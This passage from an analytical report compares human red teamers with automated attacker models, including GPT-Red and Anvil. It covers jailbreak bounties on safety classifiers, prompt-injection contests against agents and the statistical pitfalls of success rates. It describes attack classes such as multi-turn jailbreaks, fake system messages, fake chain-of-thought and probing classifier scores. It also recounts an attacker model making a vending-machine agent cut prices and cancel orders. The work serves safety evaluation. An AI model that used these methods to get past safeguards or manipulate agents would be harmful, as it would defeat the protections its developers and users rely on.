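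The assignments spread attacks fairly evenly across the chosen groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, for whom Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough participants. They also found that the chatbot was more likely to stereotype some women of colour than white men. Tests that varied race and gender separately would have missed this, because neither alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes.

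It is doubtful that STAR reduced clustering overall. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 data and a public exercise at DEF CON, and sorted them into 20 clusters by meaning. They describe STAR's clustering as low in the text, but as similar to that of the others in the caption of their map. Their counts support the caption, since the three largest clusters held 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

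The clusters did form around different subjects. STAR's largest were gender bias, racism and medical topics, all of which its instructions had targeted. In the open-ended exercises, they formed around subjects that nobody had singled out, such as help with crime in Anthropic's data and passwords in DEF CON's. Choosing the clusters is still useful because the team then knows roughly what it has covered. But the datasets came from different target models and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of assigning combinations.

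The method can also handle only so many parameters, because each one adds to what a tester must keep in mind. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five. They suggest treating the assignments as starting points for specialists, because detailed instructions may make it harder for them to use their expertise.

### What expert hours bought at Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from people attacking its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The testers tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions about weapons.

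*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, of a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the results of a week-long public demo of a later version in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5.

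| | Prototype | Public demo | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339, open to the public | Paid bounty programme |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Help with grading | Usually one retry after feedback | Automatic grader on demand | Test questions and rubrics supplied |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
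| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, plus a borderline case | None |

Sharma and colleagues made a rough estimate of the testing hours from usage logs and testers' own reports. Their 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

The results in the bottom row come from different defended systems, so they don't show a single defence that held, broke and was then repaired. The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to deploy. Cunningham and colleagues later tested a system of the same general design, with one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, tuned to refuse less than 0.1% of real traffic. After a self-reported average of 27 hours each, testers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions, at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The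 prototype's clean result is therefore weak evidence of how well a deployable version would resist attack.

The rules and participants also differed. Anthropic selected the prototype's testers from about 800 applicants, while anyone could join the demo. Demo participants could check their progress with an automatic grader, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so a demo of that length would have looked like another clean result. Four entrants passed them all in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the others used several separate jailbreaks.

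The choice of questions also affects the results. In the prototype test, attacks succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty. For the successor, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions from its previous tests and changed the payments to favour attacks that worked on more questions.

Cunningham and colleagues compare systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries, and its successor had one in about 198,000. The apparent improvement is large, but the successor's rate is based on a single discovery. If queries were independent, 198,000 queries at the older design's rate would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Because one person may send thousands of queries while developing one attack, queries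 are not independent, and the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the 12% figure implies.

The testers' work helped reveal why attacks succeeded or seemed to succeed, which a high success rate from an automated attack would not have done by itself. One report on the prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Among the other reports, most of the strongest exploited the grading by drawing out long or loosely related answers that earned points without being very useful. Later testers evaded the older design because its output classifier checked replies without the requests that prompted them. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks both together.

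A bounty programme can still miss attacks that determined experts find. Anthropic tested an intermediate version before the final successor, and no attack from the programme got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Can a crowd close the gap?

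If individual experts have blind spots, the obvious remedy is to recruit more people, whose blind spots will differ. If each tester independently has a 2% chance of trying a particular strategy, the chance that nobody tries it is 13% with 100 testers (0.98^100) and about 0.03% with 400. The demo offers some support, since a large, open group found a universal jailbreak in a week.

The calculation assumes that the testers are independent, though. If 400 people share so many ideas that they explore only as widely as 50 independent testers, the chance that they all miss the strategy rises to 36%. Some strategies also have no chance of being found, because the task doesn't allow them or nobody has a reason to try them.

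Prizes can push people towards the same attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 agent contest that had several leaderboards meant to encourage varied strategies. But the $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number and speed of successes in 44 preset scenarios, so reusing a working attack could pay better than looking for a new one. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one, which rewarded trimming known attacks.

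A large total of successful attacks can include many that are nearly the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people, excluding duplicates. The organisers identified duplicates by a digital fingerprint of the text, which removes exact copies but counts a lightly reworded attack as new.

Better task design can spread testers' effort more widely. In the OpenAI study, each worker received ten combinations of system and task type, and most combinations went to 17 people, so none depended on one person's ideas. The wording of instructions also matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* adapted instructions from five human exercises into 45 versions and had one attacker model use them to make 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the version was based on instructions with worked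 examples, and 14.4% of the time otherwise. The type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. No people took part, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to human crowds, and a higher success rate doesn't mean wider coverage. Still, the experiment supports the paper's argument that finding few harms of some kind may reflect the instructions as well as the model.

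STAR's data contain the best evidence against relying on crowds. Weidinger and colleagues plotted the three red-teaming datasets alongside real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot misbehaved. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, held 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red teamers' conversations, even though the three crowds had different instructions. A flagged reply need not be dangerous, and some of the difference may come from writing style, which can affect the clustering. Some may also come from the task. For example, STAR's testers could not upload documents, so adding more testers would not have exposed failures that depend on an uploaded file.

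## Which finds more when both attack the same target?

Neither approach consistently finds more. On one hacking-challenge site, people who used programs succeeded more often than people who typed every attempt. In two other comparisons, people broke defended models that automated attacks could not. The results disagree largely because the studies defined a single attacker differently and gave the two sides different amounts of effort. All three comparisons predate attacker models built for red teaming, such as GPT-Red. They also compare manual with automated attacks, which only roughly matches the difference between reasoning and brute force.

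### Programs against typing on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice site that the security company Dreadnode runs. In each of its 30 language-model challenges, the user tries to make a system reveal a secret string, called the flag. Users can type into a chat window or connect a program. The site checks the flag, so success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

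The headline success rates are 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. These rates count pairs of one person and one challenge, rather than attempts or sessions. Only 2.0% of all attempts succeeded. The data contain about 6,630 pairs, of which 347 involved some automation. In 160 of those, the person used only programs and succeeded 76.9% of the time. In the other 187, the person worked partly by hand and succeeded 63.1% of the time. The 69.5% combines the two groups, so it includes cases in which someone may have found the winning idea by hand.

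Users didn't tell the site which method they were using, so the team inferred it from their behaviour, first with simple rules, then with a trained classifier, and finally with two language models that read the sessions. The rules labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

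The users also chose their own methods, so the 22-point gap reflects differences between the people as well as between their methods. Someone who tries a challenge five times out of curiosity and leaves counts as a manual failure. Many users were like this. The median user sent 18 attempts in total, and 41% never solved anything. Someone who writes a program has shown more commitment and probably has more skill.

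Mulla and colleagues point out that people also tend to automate when a challenge proves difficult. This seems to have had little effect on automation's average success rate, though a concentration on hard challenges could have lowered it. If users who automated had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. So the mix of challenges doesn't explain the gap, and persistence, skill and the programs themselves remain possible causes.

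Two of the paper's examples show what each method is good at. In one, a program tried variations of a database query and got the flag on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. In the other, a person working manually reframed the forbidden request as a guessing game and succeeded on the twelfth attempt.

People working by hand had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges:

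| Challenge | Manual | Automated | Automated users (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractor: draw out protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| librarian: reach hidden database contents | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| squeeze2: get a long flag past a length limit | 57% | 50% | 6 |
| squeeze3: a harder version of the same | 9% | 0% | 2 |
| whatistheflag3: extract a secret from the instructions | 51% | 50% | 13 |

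These differences are too small to show that people have an advantage on any type of challenge. On every one of these challenges except extractor, one more automated success would have reversed the order. Some of automation's largest leads are just as uncertain. On turtle, where the target could run system commands, the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without, but only about four people had automated. The lead is more convincing on challenges that more people automated, such as bear4 (95% against 84%, with about 39 people automating) and puppeteer3 (72% against 52%, with about 32).

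Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation works better for systematic exploration and that people do better on challenges that need creative reasoning. Their figures don't consistently support this. They report that manual solvers were 13 minutes faster on the systematic challenges, the kind they say suits automation. They also give a manual solving time for a challenge called popcorn, although their table records no manual successes on it. Manual solvers were faster overall, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated solvers, but the comparison includes only successes, and people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

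*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) used the same site to test 12 language models as attackers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models could write and execute code, and each usually had ten runs of up to 100 steps on each of 70 challenges. The study also reported human results for 27 of the challenges. People had solved all 27, but no model solved brig1, brig2, extractor2, librarian or popcorn. Of the 444 people who tried extractor2, 99 had solved it.

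Even on those five challenges, people and models may not have attacked the same target. Dreadnode replaced the language model behind four of them on 25 March 2025, and some of the attacking models came out after that date. Only extractor2 kept the same model throughout, so it is the best evidence of a failure that people found and these models missed.

### Experts against six automated attacks

People did much better than automated attacks in an earlier comparison. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested experienced red teamers and six automated attacks on the same 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, using versions of a small Llama 3 model with different defences. On the three defences that the team could test with both people and automated attacks, people succeeded on between 20 and 65 percentage points more of the requests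 than all six automated attacks combined.

The results for a fourth defence, Cygnet, show how misleading a clean automated result can be. Its developers had reported that no automated attack worked, but human red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. They also had more success against Cygnet than against a rival defence, RR, even though Cygnet had looked stronger under automated attack.

Much of the difference came from the rules. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. Each human red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request with no limit on messages, and up to three people could try in succession. The automated attacks ran at their default settings, though two of them had access to the model's weights, which people lacked.

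Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. They add that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more, so equal spending might have produced a different result. The experiment does show that testing these defences with single messages had missed many failures.

### A crowd against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a more even contest, because human and automated attackers could both adapt to what the target did. The targets were AI agents with various defences against prompt injection. Each scenario paired a user's task with a harmful task that the attacker wanted the agent to carry out. More than 500 people took part in the competition overall, and the researchers also ran automated attacks on 29 of its scenarios.

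The automated side was a guided search in which one model rewrote promising injections, using feedback on earlier attempts, and another scored the results from 1 to 10. Like Rainbow Teaming, the program kept its best attempts in a grid, here sorted by length and diversity. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, or about 20 of the 29. People also used queries more efficiently overall. The best participant needed as few as 50, while the search was still at 69% after 800. More queries probably wouldn't have helped that run much, because in the researchers' wider tests the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

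The main reason for caution, which the paper itself gives, is that the human result counts all participants as one attacker, who succeeds if any of them does. A few hundred people usually tried each scenario, while the search ran once on each, with no restart if it got stuck. Even a crowd of weak attackers can do very well when their attempts are pooled this way, just as repeated tries at a forbidden request can.

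The query counts are uneven for the same reason. The budget appears to apply to each person, so 400 people with 50 queries each would have had 20,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search.

Repeating the search might have narrowed the gap, depending on whether it failed on the same scenarios each time. If it had the same 69% chance in every scenario, three independent runs would break 97% of them (1 − 0.31³). If it failed on the same nine scenarios every time, further runs would add nothing. The researchers found that results varied a lot from run to run and expect restarts to help significantly, but they did not report testing this.

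The search fared much better against individual people. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, it outperformed two and came slightly behind the best, who succeeded in 75%. This comparison is also rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The two sides also had different information. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defence, if any, they faced. When the defence was a classifier that screened for injections, the search received the classifier's confidence score. Even so, the researchers noticed no completely new strategy in its attacks, which used familiar methods such as encodings, other languages and fake system messages.

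In February 2026, AISI reported an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which counts against the view that only experts can find such failures.

### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must stand for quantities worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but comparing them would still be meaningless. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it stands for.

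To meet the first condition, testers have to specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, what access and resources they have, and how the results of many attempts combine into one result per goal. Published jailbreak studies differ on all of these, as well as on the number of attempts. In one comparison, one method had 392 attempts and its rival had one. Some studies require one attack to work on every goal, while others let the attacker tailor the attack to each goal. In some, the attackers develop their methods on the same goals used to score them.

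The goals need to be comparable too. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content requests were easier, or not even harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

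Applied to the three comparisons of people and automation, these conditions expose a different mismatch in each:

| | Crucible | HarmBench requests | Agent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher success rate | Automated, 69.5% to 47.6% | People, by 20 to 65 points | People, 100% to 69% |
| One manual attacker means | One person | Up to three people | Every participant |
| One automated attacker means | One person using any program | Six methods combined | One run of one search |
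| Limit on effort | None | 30 minutes per person; default settings for the methods | 800 queries for the search |
| Main mismatch | Users chose their own method | Only people could use several turns | A crowd faced a single run |

The two sides don't have to follow identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that different procedures can validly measure the same thing, and that identical ones can fail to do so. A person may spend several minutes on a message that a program produces in a second, so giving both 800 queries would equalise the load on the target but not the time or money spent. Testers could reasonably match queries, time or money, as long as they choose the one that fits their question and report it.

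### How counting attempts reverses the ranking

The Crucible data show how much the unit matters. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. These can't really be averages per session, because the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. If they are averages per person and challenge, the total comes to about 214,200, almost exactly the reported figure. On that reading, the results are:

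| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of person and challenge | 347 | about 6,280 |
| Pairs solved | 241 | about 2,990 |
| **Success per pair** | **69.5%** | **47.6%** |
| Attempts | about 164,000 | about 50,000 |
| **Pairs solved per 100 attempts** | **0.15** | **6.0** |

Automation's success rate was 22 points higher per person-challenge pair, but people working by hand succeeded about 40 times as often per attempt. The table counts each solved pair once, although some people submitted more than one successful attempt. Even if all of those extra successes were automated, the automated rate would be only about 0.7 per 100 attempts.

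Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Success per challenge is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker will eventually succeed. If the company can block an account after a few dozen suspicious messages, success per attempt matters more.

The ranking can also reverse with the choice of metric, even when both sides get the same number of attempts. In Dawson and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each had ten runs on each of the 70 challenges. Gemini solved more challenges at least once (27 versus 24), but GPT-4o succeeded in a larger share of its runs (20.3% versus 16.9%) because it was more reliable on the challenges it could solve. The number of challenges solved is the better guide for finding failures, though it can't replace a measure of coverage.

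Success per attempt is also easy to distort. In the competition behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, 28.8% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in one scenario, and 43.7% worked when the researchers added a defence called Spotlighting. Repeat submissions are a more likely explanation for the increase than the defence helping attackers. Participants who had found a working attack probably kept resubmitting shorter versions to win the prize for brevity, and every version counted as another success.

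### When the judge favours one side

Even if everything else matches, the judge's errors can create a difference. Suppose the true success rate is α. The judge correctly recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes. The expected recorded rate is then:

recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of attacks truly succeed on each of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the recorded success rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the recorded rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. The first system appears much less safe, though only the judge's errors differ.

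Judge errors can also distort a comparison of two kinds of attack on the same target. Gibberish strings found by automated search can produce confused replies, which some judges misclassify as harmful. Attacks that people write in ordinary language are less likely to confuse the target, so these errors may inflate the automated success rate more than the human one. Switching judges can even reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a language model judge.

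Their critique does not apply to red teaming that looks for examples of failure and makes no claim about rates. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, however many people or queries it took to find. By that standard, each side in these comparisons missed weaknesses that the other found. The crowd broke about nine agent scenarios that the search had missed. Crucible's deeptweak challenge required very precisely adjusted inputs, and nine of the roughly 16 people who used programs got the flag, while none of the roughly 17 who worked only by hand did.

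## Can capable models do the expert's reasoning?

Once people set the goal, the best attacker models can now do most of the work of finding a way to reach it. In several tests in 2026, they got further than expert testers, and usually much faster. They are weaker at covering the full range of strategies. When Anthropic compared people's attacks with those of its own system, the people had tried more kinds, but the system did better with most of the kinds both had used.

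In all of these tests, someone had already written down what the attacker should make the target do and how to recognise success, so the tests don't measure whether an attacker can find failures that nobody has specified.

### How self-play trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. It sends an attack, observes how the target responds, and revises the attack, much as a human tester would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attacker, which the company trained with reinforcement learning to target the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.

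OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defender models learn at the same time. With the earlier example of an assistant that summarises café reviews, a round might go like this:

1. The trainers choose a scenario with a threat model, which fixes what the attacker controls and what counts as success. GPT-Red might control one review and succeed if the summary ends with a poem about soup.
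2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees what the defender does, and tries again.
3. The defender tries to finish the user's task, which is to summarise the reviews.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure. The defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the summary.
5. Training makes the rewarded behaviour of both models more likely, and another round begins.

The defender has to complete the summary because it could otherwise win by ignoring everything it reads. In the real scenarios, GPT-Red might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

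Reinforcement learning usually narrows an attacker to a few tactics, and self-play partly counteracts this. Suppose one tactic works 90% of the time and another 20%. Against a fixed target, training will favour the first indefinitely. If the defenders learn to resist it and its success rate drops to 5%, the second tactic succeeds four times as often, and training shifts the attacker towards it. This still doesn't guarantee variety, because an attacker rewarded for success can do well with a single tactic that beats the current defenders.

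OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training its GPT-5.6 models. After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Because GPT-Red also wrote the training injections, the rate is little guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol would handle injections that GPT-Red never writes.

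### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.5

To test whether GPT-Red could attack in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI rebuilt the arena from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Human red teamers and GPT-Red separately proposed attacks on GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%.

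This reverses the result in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where a crowd broke every scenario and an automated search broke 69%. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than that search, but whether the human results are individual or pooled may also matter. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of people, attempts or hours behind the 13%. If 13% is a typical individual's success rate, and each person had the same independent chance on every scenario, then ten people together would break 75% of the scenarios (1 − 0.87^10) and thirteen would match GPT-Red. If the 13% combines many people's efforts, GPT-Red's lead is much more impressive.

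GPT-Red also attacked a working product. Andon Labs, a company that builds AI-run businesses as experiments, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office with an AI agent in charge. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum;
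- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

This is a single case, but it shows that GPT-Red could develop an attack on a copy and make it work on the original. GPT-Red needed a close copy to practise on, which an outside attacker might not have.

OpenAI also tested how much the special training had added by comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which received instructions to attack but no red-teaming training. In ten scenarios, the attackers tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens. With only ten scenarios, each success changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the comparison isolates the effect of training only if the two attackers had similar general ability beforehand.

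The best evidence that GPT-Red can produce new ideas is an attack class that an early version found. OpenAI calls it "fake chain-of-thought", after the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the team told MIT Technology Review that they had never seen this class before, though others may have. The discovery is still a change from 2024, when OpenAI found that its automated attackers either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed.

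SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) also reports two weaknesses that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention. It says that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited reach with injections in images, and that OpenAI will keep human testers working on both. The article doesn't give a source for this, but the most likely one is the interviews it quotes, which GPT-Red's creators gave to MIT Technology Review.

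Revising an attack between attempts is a different skill from leading a target through one long conversation. If the report is right, the gap could be large, because most successful human attacks in the earlier HarmBench comparison took more than one turn.

### Anvil against bounty hunters and experts

Anvil, which Anthropic presented in November 2026, relies mainly on the general reasoning and agent skills of the company's Claude models. It starts many separate Claude sessions, which attack the target in parallel and adjust their requests after each reply. Researchers can give it starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns.

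The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised the results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals confirms the main biosecurity result, while the other figures rest on the outlet's summary.

| | Biological weapons questions | Cyberattack tasks | Leaks of hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | Get detailed harmful answers past a safety classifier | Get a guarded model to carry out a whole attack in a simulation | Get a guarded model to reveal reasoning it should keep hidden |
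| Best human results | In one bounty, a severe jailbreak for 1 of 8 questions and weaker ones for 3 | 11 reported successes in 22 combinations, 2 of them under the strict rule | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests |
| Anvil's results | More severe than the best human result in 23 of 24 comparisons, equal in 1 | Success in all 24 combinations | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

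The human figures for biosecurity come from a bounty in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. The 24 comparisons draw on bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic then gave Anvil the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours. The comparisons are not 24 independent trials, because each question is repeated and an approach that suits it may well work on more than one generation of classifier.

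The result met a roadmap goal called "world-class internal red-teaming" well before its target date of 1 January 2027. The goal required the automated system's findings, taken together, to be more substantial than those from the bounties. Anthropic decided that they were and marked the goal complete on 19 October.

Anvil also did better on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic compared three of Anvil's with the two best candidates that people had submitted in the latest bounty, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

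In the cyber test, outside experts could attempt six tasks on each of four model endpoints, the interfaces through which programs reach a model. They tried 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success on 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used a less guarded or unguarded helper model to write or run attack code. The rules required the guarded target to complete every step, so only two successes counted. Anvil met this standard in all 24 combinations, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours. The strict count better measures how well the target's safeguards held, but a real attacker could also use a helper model, so the experts' 11 reported successes may better indicate the practical danger.

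Another set of cyber tests measured how much work the safeguards added. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. On the hardest benchmark, where the target had to exploit old flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anvil averaged about 2,800 messages per task.

The leak comparison has the most striking ratio, 235 to 1, but it compares only each side's first success, which can depend on luck. Still, by the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had produced leaks on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks were about equally severe on both sides, so Anvil's advantage was its speed and the number of tasks it broke.

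The experts probably also used programs to send most of their attacks. They took a little over 27 hours to find their first leak and sent 102,200 requests in that time, about one a second. The comparison is therefore between people and Claude directing automated attacks, and Claude did so more efficiently.

### Which strategies each side used

The strategy comparison in the biosecurity work is more useful for judging whether a model can think of everything an expert would, which success and speed don't show. Anthropic's researchers sampled attack records from both sides, had Claude describe the methods in them, and grouped the descriptions into 54 strategies.

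| | People used it | People did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anvil used it** | 30 | 6 |
| **Anvil did not use it** | 18 | unknown |

People used 48 of the 54 known strategies (89%) and Anvil used 36 (67%). Eighteen strategies (a third of the total) appeared only in people's attacks, and six (a ninth) only in Anvil's.

Anvil's average score was higher than people's on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. If each side had an equal chance of scoring higher on each strategy, Anvil would score higher on 21 or more only about 2% of the time. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

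Some of the 18 human strategies that Anvil didn't use may have been worth trying. Their median score was 0.38, so about half scored at least that high, and a few may have matched Anvil's best. The scores also depend on how skilfully the testers carried out each strategy. Since Anvil usually scored higher than people with the shared strategies, it might also have done so with these. The ranking holds only for the classifiers tested. After Anthropic blocks the strongest strategies, a weaker one may be the best that remains.

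Other features of the comparison could exaggerate Anvil's gap. The researchers grouped samples rather than full records, so a strategy Anvil used could be missing from its sample. If a strategy made up 1% of Anvil's attacks, a random sample of 100 would miss it 37% of the time. The human attacks also come from many people, each with their own habits, while Anvil's sessions all run on Claude. A single expert might have used far fewer than 48 strategies.

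The number of strategies also depends on how finely Claude divided them. A different grouping might count two human strategies as one, or split one of Anvil's into three. Even two distinct strategies may expose the same failure region. The overlap is still valuable, partly because it allows an estimate of how many strategies neither side found.

On these figures, Anvil's main advantage was in carrying out attacks, while the bounty hunters found a wider variety of strategies. 智东西 notes that Anvil reproduced most of the human strategies (30 of 48). But the other 18 outnumber the strategies that only Anvil found, so a company that wanted to know what else attackers might try would have learned more from adding bounty hunters to Anvil than the reverse.

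### How fair the comparison was

Anvil has tools for probing a classifier's scores, which Anthropic's previous automated system lacked. An attacker can learn much more from a score than from a refusal. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.50, and two reworded requests score 0.95 and 0.55. Both are blocked, but the second is the better starting point for another attempt. A tester who sees only refusals can't tell which request came closer to passing. If the bounty participants had no scores, some of Anvil's lead came from better information.

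Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access made American and British government red teamers more effective. A fairer test of reasoning would therefore give a group of experts everything Anvil has, including the scores and the ability to run many sessions at once.

If researchers drew the starting strategies from earlier human attacks, some of the 30 shared strategies were people's ideas that Anvil only put into practice. Making them work would still count in the model's favor, but it would not show that the model could have come up with them. But the starting strategies also make the 18 gaps stronger evidence of Anvil's limits, because Anvil missed those strategies even with some help.

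Time is hard to compare because Anvil works in parallel. If 100 sessions ran for 48 hours, they would total 4,800 hours of attacking, more than eleven times the 430 hours that people spent in the bounty. A company with two days to test a model before release cares about elapsed time, but the number of requests is a better basis for judging skill. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests.

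Anthropic also built the attacker and the target, ran the bounties, and decided whether it had met its own goal. It has conflicting incentives, since the same result is a success for its red-teaming programme and an embarrassment for its classifiers. This matters more in some tests than in others. In one of the cyber benchmarks, the target has to exploit a flaw and read a protected string, so there is little room for interpretation. The severity rating of an answer about biological weapons depends much more on the judge. The strategy comparison depends on Claude's descriptions of attacks that Claude wrote.

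Some evidence suggests that Anvil's findings matter outside the laboratory. As Anthropic improved its safeguards against reasoning leaks, the number of requests Anvil needed to get substantial leaks in half of its sessions rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that it changed other defences too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Anvil.

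### What a capable attacker depends on

Anthropic found that Anvil generally broke through the target's safeguards more often when it used a stronger Claude model. A test in which a weak attacker model fails is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe, and testers may need to repeat it whenever a better attacker becomes available.

The tools around the model also matter. With similar attack budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks, while the previous automated system completed 75. The earlier system could rewind a conversation and try a different reply, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies.

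An attacker model may also refuse to attack. When Anthropic turned on safeguards for the Claude model inside Anvil, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anthropic can turn these safeguards off for its own staff, but outside testers usually can't. This is one reason to use uncensored open models, as Franco did in his tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But if those models are weaker than the ones Anthropic can use, independent tests will tend to find fewer failures than Anthropic's own.

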